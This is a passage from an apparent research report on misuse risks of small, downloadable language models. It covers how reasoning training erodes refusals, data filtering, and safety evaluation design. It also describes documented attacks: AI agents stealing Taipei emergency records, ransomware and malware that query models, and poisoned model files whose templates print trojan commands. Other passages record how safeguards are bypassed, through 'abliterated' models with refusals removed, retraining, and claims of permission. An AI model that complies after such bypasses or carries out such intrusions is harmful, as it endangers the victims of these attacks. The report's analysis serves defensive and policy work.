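One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, which accounts for most of that group's average. Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives beginners meaningful help is too strong, because everyone in the trial had a model and nobody knows how they would have done without one. The outlier also deserves more attention than the median, since misuse needs only one person to succeed. Still, most people made no real progress, even though the work was only on paper.

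None of these trials measured the effect of a small model alone. Hong's team chose leading models, Zhang's participants could switch between several, and even Beam, which is smaller than Kimi K3, has 501 billion parameters. The capability lag allows a rough estimate of that effect. If the best models that run on a single card are a year or somewhat more behind the frontier, those available in late 2026 should be about as capable as the models in the 2025 laboratory trial, though possibly with weaker factual knowledge. A small model would then give a beginner a lot of help with written questions and modest help with laboratory work.

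### Refusals after reasoning training

Refusals are the only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model, and training a model to reason can weaken them. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary assistants of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with reasoning models of the same sizes. The ordinary assistants gave harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests, while the versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so for 80%.

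Some pairs do not compare a student with the model it was trained from. DeepSeek trained its smallest student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but Kini and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general assistant. Some of the 60-point gap may therefore reflect safety training that the students never had, rather than training that distillation erased, although the outcome for users is the same either way.

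The study also measured other behaviour and compared three ways of training a reasoning model.

| Average result | Ordinary assistants | Fine-tuned on worked solutions | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Harmless moral questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

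The paper's summary chart shows a decline in all six areas, but the results come from different kinds of training. The safety result comes from distilled models, the stereotyping result from reinforcement learning and the other four from supervised fine-tuning. No method did worst in every area. Distillation reduced leaks of personal data from 22% to 5% when the prompt included examples of protecting it. All three methods made models refuse harmless moral questions more often. Reasoning training therefore seems to disrupt which requests a model refuses, rather than simply making it more compliant.

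*OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds open training data for reasoning models, found a similar loss of safety at 7 billion parameters. The project also developed the three OpenThinker models below.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary assistant) | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 36.8% | 4.4% |
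| OpenThinker2-7B | 42.8% | 2.4% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 55.5% | 5.6% |

The project attributes the rise to supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, which eroded the safety training that the Qwen models already had. The project added no safety training to OpenThinker3. Refusals of harmless requests barely changed, unlike in Kini's study, but the two studies used very different questions.

Another of DeepSeek's student models, with 8 billion parameters, complied with 44% of harmful requests in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). As the title indicates, further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even though its internal activity still separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

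Developers can reduce this loss by adding safety training afterwards. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a method that cut harmful answers from 19.6% to 4.5% in Qwen3-8B and largely preserved its reasoning. In DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, the same method cut harmful answers only from 50% to 42%.

Cruder safety training can make a model much less useful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model, which refused 36% and 41% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the original.

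Larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When Reflection AI increased the size of the model it used to teach Beam about safety from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, refusals of harmless requests nearly halved, while refusals of harmful ones fell slightly. But size is not the only factor. Reflection also gave the 13 models it tested 398 high-risk biology requests. Muse Glimmer refused 77% of them, the highest share of any model, and it answered nearly all the harmless ones. Beam refused 65% and gpt-oss-120b 61%. None of the other ten refused more than 36%, so most of the models would answer most such requests without any tampering.

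Comparisons between refusal studies need care, especially for the smallest models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same answers for compliance and for harmfulness. These can differ because a model may agree to a dangerous request and then produce nonsense that helps no one. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. The paper suggests that small models write less coherent answers, which makes grading less reliable.

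Good refusals would still do little to stop a determined attacker who has the weights, because further training can remove the refusals. People have already modified many open-weight models to no longer refuse and published the results. In OpenAI's own test, further training brought gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general abilities.

Refusals in closed models may not be much of an obstacle either. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. However, many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory work that a model has little reason to refuse, which weakens this evidence.

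### Removing hazardous material before training

A developer who can't reliably train a model to withhold dangerous information can try to keep the model from learning it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material relevant to biological weapons.

Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list and kept any document with fewer than two of them. Over 90% of the collection passed this step. In one version of the filter, a small language model then reviewed the rest and kept those it judged harmless. The stricter version removed every document with two or more listed terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

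The team tested the models on biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

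The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. Even after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, they resisted far better than models with other defences, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of their original training text, so the experiment doesn't show what much longer training would achieve.

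Filtering training data may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous subjects. With tokens removed, their largest, 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects were weaker in smaller models. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses a subject, which made medical knowledge harder to restore in a 113-million-parameter model. Its largest model has about a billion parameters, and the paper warns that the results may not carry over to hazardous subjects or larger models.

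A filter on training data has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. A thorough filter also removes useful text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the Deep Ignorance classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer who wants a model for medical research may not accept that loss.

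A model can learn some of what it lacks from another model's outputs. In chemistry, Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on a safeguarded frontier model's outputs recovered about 40% of the capability gap between the two models. Training data also has to be filtered before training, so filtering can't change the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

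A more basic problem is that a model can use information from documents it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did about as well on the hazardous-biology questions as the unfiltered one. A second defence, which disrupts how a model processes such material, made the models worse at using the passage. None of the defences held against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. A small model's ignorance therefore offers protection only until someone supplies the missing information, as the worm's harness did by looking up published flaws.

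O'Brien's team replies that a person who can find the right documents could read them without a model, so the model adds little. This argument is good for specialists but weaker for beginners, who may have the papers and need someone to explain them. Even with an explanation, beginners would still have to do the practical work that most people in the laboratory trial failed to finish.

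## Use and misuse seen outside the laboratory

Companies run small reasoning models on phones and laptops and use them for routine steps inside larger agent systems. In most publicly known cases of serious misuse, the attackers used models on someone else's servers. The clearest exception is a hacker in Taiwan whose attack agents ran almost entirely on local models because commercial ones refused to help. Investigators know this only because he left his server exposed, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence about how often people misuse local models.

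### Phones, laptops and private data

Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 1.17 billion parameters, needs less than 900 MB of memory, according to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*. The layers of a standard language model compare each new token with all the earlier ones. Liquid AI replaced some of these layers with ones that process only neighbouring tokens, which takes less computation and memory. In the company's tests on ordinary processors, including a Samsung phone's, the model wrote about twice as fast as Qwen3-1.7B and used about 45% less memory.

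The model is a poor source of facts. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers and runs from −100 to 100, it scored −83, compared with −66 for Qwen3-8B and −23 for DeepSeek V3.2. Liquid AI's ordinary assistant of the same size scored −75, so the reasoning training may have made the model more likely to guess. Liquid AI recommends the reasoning model for agent tasks, extracting data and answering questions from supplied documents, and advises against using it for programming or tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

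VentureBeat lists the usual reasons for running a model on the device: sensitive data stays there, the software works without an internet connection, and the company pays no fee per request. The company also decides when the model changes, whereas a provider can alter or withdraw a hosted model. Power use can be very low. In Google's tests, 25 conversations with the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 used less than 1% of a phone's battery, though a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per answer would use far more.

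Licences can limit deployment as much as a model's ability does. Meta's licence for its MobileLLM-R1 models forbids commercial use, and Liquid AI's free licence covers only organisations with annual revenue of up to $10 million.

### Small models inside larger agents

An agent may call a language model dozens of times during one task, and many of those calls are simple. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, researchers at Nvidia argue that small models should handle most of these calls. They reason that each call uses only a narrow part of a general model's ability, so a small model fine-tuned for that kind of call should be good enough. It should also be less likely to break the strict output format the software expects, because it was trained on only that format. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175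 billion parameters.

The agent's own records can supply the training data. A developer logs the calls, removes private information, groups similar calls and trains a small model for each group. The researchers suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough, and they would keep a large model for open-ended conversation and difficult reasoning.

They estimate how many calls small models could take over in three existing agents.

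| Agent | What it does | Calls a small model could handle |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates the staff of a software company | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates office workflows | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates programs through the screen | 70% |

These are judgements about the kinds of call each agent makes. The researchers did not replace the models and measure what happened.

The main objection is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. The researchers reply that fine-tuning and extra test-time compute can close the gap, and that agents already break hard problems into easy steps. But small differences in reliability add up over many steps. In an invented example, an agent makes 50 calls, and one uncorrected error ruins the task. A large model that makes such an error in 0.1% of calls completes 95% of tasks. If a small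 model takes over 30 of the calls and makes an error in 1% of them, the agent completes only about 73%. Software that checks each step could recover much of the loss.

The cost advantage of small models is also less clear than their serving prices suggest, because a provider can keep a large general model busy with requests from many customers, while a specialised small model may sit idle for much of the day. The researchers accept that this question is open. Their case for small models is convincing for repetitive steps that a program can check, but much weaker for planning and recovering from errors, which they mostly leave to large models.

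### Downloads and local servers

Nobody knows how many people run small models, because a downloaded model can run without sending usage data to anyone. One clue is the number of servers running Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. In May 2026, a security notice from Taiwan's Administrative Enforcement Agency, *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), reported that a flaw in Ollama probably affected over 300,000 servers. That figure doesn't show which models the servers run, and it probably leaves out many personal laptops.

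More is known about models whose refusals have been removed, often called "abliterated" models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with this or a similar label in July 2026. New ones appear quickly. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, on 14 August 2026. Engenious reports that someone uploaded an uncensored version the next day and that it had 4,285 downloads by 17 August.

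Download counts don't identify who downloaded a model or why. Some users want to test their own security or are tired of refusals to harmless requests, and some downloads may be automated. Still, the figures show that an attacker rarely needs the skill to remove refusals, because someone else has usually done it already.

### Known cases and the models behind them

| Case | Model | Where the model ran | Who was responsible |
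|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Locally | New York University researchers, who confirmed it |
| PROMPTSTEAL, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Hugging Face's hosted service | The Russian state group APT28, according to Google |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic's hosted service | A state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Unidentified | Unknown | Attackers outside Taiwan, according to its digital ministry |
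| BOSSAI, 2026 | Models with refusals removed | Locally | One man, according to Acronis; investigators have three suspects |

PromptLock is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It contains written instructions instead of finished attack code. When it runs, it sends them to gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, and the model writes scripts that search, copy and encrypt files. The scripts differ each time, which makes them harder for antivirus software to recognise.

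The security company ESET found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, and called it the first AI-powered ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ESET had not seen it in real attacks. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* then identified it as a university prototype. A member of the team told CyberScoop that they had uploaded it during final testing and that no major antivirus product detected it (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*). The case shows that a model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card can write the scripts such an attack needs, and that a malware sample alone may not reveal whether a criminal or a researcher made it.

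Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how the hacking group APT28 used the malware PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in June 2025. The program was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for Windows commands to collect system information and copy documents, then ran whatever commands the model returned. Google had not seen malware query a language model in a live operation before. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, also links the malware to APT28, so the attribution is fairly strong.

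At 4 bits per parameter, this model would fit on a consumer graphics card, but APT28 used a hosted copy, probably through stolen access tokens. Few victims would have had a suitable card, and a 16 GB model would have been hard to hide on their machines. But because the model was hosted, Hugging Face could cut off the malware by cancelling the tokens.

The model may have contributed very little. An expert quoted in eSecurity Planet's *APT28’s Toolkit* points out that the commands were standard, and that a competent author would have written them into the program. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that Google did not confirm that this part of the malware worked reliably.

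The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed relied much more on the model's ability. An agent carried out an estimated 80–90% of the operation, with only occasional human direction, according to You and colleagues. Anthropic could reconstruct what happened because the attackers were using its service.

Attackers still wanted hosted models in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who register accounts automatically and exploit free trials to get premium models cheaply and anonymously. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini, which returns where to tap or swipe. A Windows program found by Cisco's security team requests instructions from four hosted models, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant*.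 These attackers apparently valued ability and convenience more than privacy, although Google is more likely to notice misuse of its own model.

### A hacker who turned to local models

*BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes a man in Taiwan who built a system of 12 AI agents and aimed it at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The agents collected data or got into systems at about ten of those organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). He used them to steal dispatch records that covered seven districts of Taipei and included the times and street-level locations of emergencies.

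Commercial models helped him build the infrastructure but refused to look for flaws or exploit them. Chinese open models also refused, and their responses included lectures about the law. He therefore used local models that did not refuse to carry out the attacks. The Nvidia researchers recommend a similar division of labour, but he chose the local models because they complied.

Acronis found that the local models he switched to were less effective and short of computing resources. One scan reported a nonexistent critical flaw at a disaster-response centre, much like the false alarms that small models raised in tests on source code. The agents also skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task, and the hacker had to paste one agent's output into another by hand. A local model isn't necessarily small, but the shortage of computing resources suggests that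 his hardware was fairly modest.

Acronis is highly confident that one person in the city of Hualien ran the system. Taiwan's investigators have identified three suspects and detained two, and they suspect that the hackers sold ambulance data to funeral homes, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026). Both accounts could be right if the other two suspects only helped sell the data.

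A separate attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 was more successful, but there is less evidence about which model was used. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that agents mapped 21 connected systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack and said it combined conventional hacking with AI agents, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. TechRadar notes that the security company that first described the attack did not identify the model and was inconsistent about whether the attackers had installed backdoors. It is therefore unclear from this case whether small models are capable of such an attack.

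### Whether refusals push attackers towards local models

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes records of prompts that Cisco's Talos security team collected from attackers' own machines. The attackers mostly used hosted coding tools, and simply claiming to have permission was usually enough to get help. This suggests that many attackers have no need to switch to local models. BOSSAI suggests that refusals in hosted models can drive attackers to local ones, and one attacker in the Talos records did abandon a model that refused and complete the task with an uncensored one.

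Enterprise DNA mentions a similar switch, in which an attacker used DeepSeek against more than 460 servers after controls on Claude and OpenAI's models blocked the attempts. If safeguards on hosted models improve, more attackers will probably switch. Some will then have to use weaker models, as the BOSSAI hacker did, but the companies that run hosted models will also see less of what attackers do.

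### Fraud, propaganda and abusive content

Small models may matter most for misuse that needs little ability. A scam email has to persuade only a few recipients, and the scammer can check the text before sending it. Google found in 2025 that almost every notable AI tool advertised on criminal forums offered help with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money). A model with a few billion parameters can write fluent phishing messages, and victims can't tell which model wrote them.

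Influence campaigns also use AI mostly for routine work such as research, translation and drafting. Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen no breakthrough in the campaigns' capabilities by May 2026, although one pro-Russian campaign appears to have cloned journalists' voices. A better model may add little, since these campaigns already produced plenty of material without AI, and getting people to believe it is harder than producing it.

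Misuse for threats, harassment and extremist material depends mainly on whether the model will write the text. In a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, abliterated open-weight models had almost no safeguards left. Someone who writes such text at home reveals nothing until they send or publish it, and even then the model they used usually remains unknown.

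### What investigators can still see

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as evidence that the models are safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how often misuse would become public. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious misuse of a local model had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none would become public would be about 60% for ten cases and about 8% for 50. At that rate, a lack of public cases would be weak evidence against a few hidden cases and fairly good evidence against a large number.

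Harm is often easier to detect than the use of a model. A company may discover that someone has stolen its data without learning whether AI was involved. In a 2026 case, Google concluded with high confidence that criminals had used a model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw, because their script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google did not think the model was Gemini but could not identify it.

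The best evidence comes from attackers' own machines. The BOSSAI server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations and the hacker's command history. Police could find similar records on a seized device, unless the owner had deleted or encrypted them. Malware samples can also contain the name of the model they call, as PromptLock and PROMPTSTEAL did.

A defender might notice malware contacting Hugging Face or Google to use a model, but You and colleagues point out that running the model locally removes this chance of detection. Defenders could still notice the scans and login attempts that reach the target, or the gigabytes of memory that a model takes up on a victim's machine.

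Traces of an attack can also lead to the wrong person, such as the owner of a server the attacker used. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent that takes over models on other people's exposed servers and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

Download sites are easier to inspect. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. In the main campaign, attackers hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model files and altered the template that wraps each prompt so that the model would print a command to unpack the trojan. Not every download led to an infection, because the user still had to run the command. People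 who choose local models for privacy can evidently become targets too.

### Which safeguards survive a download

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present | Present, but users can remove them |
| Output filters | The provider runs them | Work only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring | The provider can read its logs | Any logs stay with the user |
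| Account bans | The provider can cut off a user | There is no account to ban |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Filtered training data | The missing knowledge stays missing | The same, until someone retrains the model or supplies documents |

PROMPTSTEAL falls between the two columns because its model was open-weight, but the company hosting it could keep logs and cancel access. Rules for hosting companies could therefore affect some misuse of open-weight models, though not misuse by people who can run the models on their own graphics cards.

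Download sites can also remove a model, but this only makes it harder for casual users to find. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed up. Licence terms offer even less protection. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models, although Meta's licence prohibited this. They also note that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls on them to concentrate on safety work before release, because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterwards.

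A target's defences work regardless of which model the attacker uses. The BOSSAI agents got into one company's database with a default password and found patient data on a site that required no login. They took data from a lender and three Thai universities through SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker insert database commands through a website's input. Changing the password, requiring a login and fixing the SQL injection flaws would have stopped these attacks, even though the local models had no safeguards left.

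## What the evidence means for safety evaluations

The laws that require developers to assess catastrophic risks select models mainly by training computation, so they leave out nearly all small models. This is reasonable while frontier models reach dangerous abilities first, but nobody has to check when small models catch up. A realistic test would give a small model as many attempts, documents and tools as an attacker could, and would count only finished tasks. Testing every small model this way would cost too much, so public institutes should probably screen many of them cheaply and examine a few in depth.

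### Which models the laws cover

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). Its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

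The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, above which a language model normally counts as general-purpose. California's SB 53 applies from 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* is the source for the duties in the last row.

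| Threshold in operations | Law | What the developer must do | Multiple of Limite's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU AI Act | Document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data | 58 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | 5,800 |
| 10²⁶ | SB 53 | Publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, with further duties for large companies | 58,000 |

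Limite, trained with 1.71 × 10²¹ operations, is an extreme case. It would probably fall outside the EU's rules even with more training, because the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks.

More general small models come closer to the thresholds. Under the Commission's suggested rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training a dense 3-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10²³ operations, or a fifteenth of the EU's upper threshold. A dense 30-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens reaches about two thirds of the threshold, and would cross it at roughly 56 trillion tokens. The upper threshold may therefore soon cover a few of the largest models that fit on a consumer graphics card, but none that fit on a phone.

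Defenders of these thresholds usually argue that they are only a first filter. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. The European Commission admits that computation is an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one for now. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. In *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

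The EU's exception may be less useful for small models than it sounds. The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise. Suppose a small model in 2027 has the same capabilities that alarmed regulators in a 2026 frontier model. Frontier models will have improved by then, so the small model may not qualify, even though far more people can run it. The Commission can also act on a model's "impact", which might cover a small model that is very widely used.

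Most of the pressure to change the threshold has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ and that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which explains the threshold, lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because models can reach the same ability with less computation, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more ordinary models will pass it. The threshold would have to be far lower to cover Limite, and it would then also cover thousands of harmless models.

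### Whether a teacher's computation counts

Under the EU guidelines, a small model's total training computation doesn't include the computation used to train its teacher models, even though much of a good small model's ability comes from them. The developer does have to count the computation a teacher uses to write private training data, including any answers the developer throws away, but not the computation used to generate data that anyone can download.

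Only a small part of the teacher's compute counts toward Limite's total. VibeThinker-3B, the teacher, used about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations to write the 26 billion tokens that Limite learned from, at about two operations per parameter for each token. That adds 9% to Limite's total, or somewhat more with the rejected solutions. If Alibaba trained VibeThinker's base model on 18 trillion tokens, the amount used for a similar model among the Commission's examples, that stage alone took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, which is nearly 190 times Limite's total but only a thirtieth of the EU's upper threshold.

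New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped this clause. The clause would have missed small models anyway, since VibeThinker-1.5B's post-training, for example, cost $7,800, less than 0.2% of the threshold.

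If all the compute used to train a teacher model counted toward the small model's total, someone who fine-tuned a tiny model on 17,000 public solutions from a frontier model would cross the same threshold as the frontier model's developer. The EU's exclusion of that compute is therefore sensible as a legal rule, but a tester deciding which small models to examine should still want to know which models produced their training data.

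### How many attempts to allow

Someone who owns a graphics card can run a small model again and again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 6% | 78% |
| 1% | 5% | 47% | over 99.9% |
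| 5% | 23% | 96% | over 99.9% |

At an assumed 50 tokens per second and 20,000 tokens per attempt, one card can make 64 attempts in about seven hours and 1,500 in a week. AISI allowed five attempts at each of its narrow hacking tasks. That is enough to compare models, but it can miss an ability that a patient attacker would find. A model that succeeds 45% of the time will fail all five attempts in about one test in 20. If a model fails 64 times in a row, a tester can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 5%.

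Testers can also set the test budget in money, to match what an attacker could spend. One of AISI's long network tests cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which would pay for about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each run independently had a 1% chance of completing the attack, V4-Pro would have about an even chance of completing it at least once in 71 runs.

The formula overestimates how much repeated attempts help when a model keeps failing for the same reason. Suppose a model always solves 5% of tasks and never solves the rest. Its average success rate and its pass@64 are both 5%, but the formula predicts a pass@64 of 96%. The Virginia agent behaved much like this, since it broke into the same two services in every run. Testers therefore need to run the model repeatedly on each task, because they can't work out pass@k from an average success rate.

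Repetition also helps only someone who can recognise success. A hacker sees at once whether a command worked, but a beginner with 64 different laboratory procedures, of which 5% are correct, can't tell which ones those are. One picked at random still has a 5% chance of being right, and testing them in the laboratory would take 20 attempts on average, or 40 weeks at a fortnight each. It makes sense to report pass@k for hacking and, for laboratory advice, how often the single answer a user would follow is correct.

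### Testing with and without documents

Many tests of dangerous knowledge are closed-book, so the model has to answer from memory. An open-book version gives the model reference documents or a search tool. If a model fails the closed-book test but passes the open-book one, it lacked only information, which an attacker can supply. If it fails both, it probably lacks the skill to use the information. This distinction matters most for small models, because they seem weakest at recalling facts.

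How a model gets documents affects what an evaluation measures. Giving it the passage that contains the answer, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models, shows the most that documents could help. Giving it a large collection to search is closer to what an attacker would do and also tests whether the model can find the right passage. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a browser partly because OpenAI had already found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. A developer that filters its training data and then reports only closed-book scores, from tests without documents, will make its model look safer than it is.

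Tests with people also need a group that gets documents but no model. Suppose 10% of beginners complete a task with no help, 30% with a set of documents, and 35% with the documents and a model. The documents add 20 percentage points, and the model adds 5. Without the documents-only group, researchers would attribute all 25 points to the model.

### Harnesses and further training

Developers of open-weight models have often reported what share of unsafe requests the released model refuses. Wallace and colleagues criticise this practice because an attacker can retrain the model before using it. A test of the released version mainly measures what someone could do with it without retraining it.

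A tester should at least remove the model's refusals, which for popular models may only mean downloading a version that someone else has modified. The tester should then try the best public harness for the task and some further training. Testers can't easily predict which of these will matter most. Wallace's team briefly tried supervised fine-tuning and extra supporting software for hacking, and they helped little, whereas the harness was central to the Toronto worm.

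Each training run of a small model costs little, so testers can afford to copy an attacker's methods. One thorough test may also cover several models. OpenAI retrained only gpt-oss-120b, but if the 20-billion-parameter version had similar training, the larger model's results are probably a safe upper limit for it. This would not apply to a small model with its own specialised training.

### Whole tasks and false alarms

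Scores on isolated steps can overstate or understate a model's ability to complete a whole attack. A full attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would complete the attack in only 19% of runs. If it notices each failure and gets one more independent try, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes the attack in 92% of runs. Testers can't tell from scores on separate skills whether a model can recover from its mistakes.

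Testing separate skills is still useful because it helps explain why a longer attack failed. This is one reason AISI uses both kinds of test. Its 70 narrow tasks range from 18 suitable for people with little security experience to 8 that need an expert with ten years or more. The main result should be the share of whole tasks completed, along with any help a person gave. If a researcher had to choose the target function, repair a tool or pass one agent's output to another, the model did only part of the work.

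A test of whether a model can find flaws in code should also include plenty of code without flaws, and testers should report how many false alarms a person would have to check for each real flaw.

### Retesting after release

People can learn to do more with a downloaded model even though its weights stay the same. Fort's scanner greatly improved gpt-oss-20b's results on one file within weeks of his first tests. A safety test done at release can therefore be out of date long before people stop using the model.

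Comparisons between models may stay valid longer than absolute scores. When AISI repeated its narrow tests with more tasks and a much higher limit of 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. If that holds for small models too, testers could retest a few of them whenever a better harness appears and assume that similar models have improved by similar amounts.

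The AI Act requires developers to keep reassessing a model's risks throughout its life, but only if the EU classes the model as a systemic risk. Nobody has this duty for most small models. A late warning can't bring back the copies people have downloaded, but defenders can still use it to decide which flaws to repair first.

### Added risk and total risk

A developer can judge a release by the risk it adds beyond that of models already available, or by how dangerous the model is in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues did both, comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's fixed standard for high risk. In biology, a model meets that standard if it gives beginners meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI gave more weight than before to the comparison with other models, because a developer has few ways to intervene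 after publishing weights.

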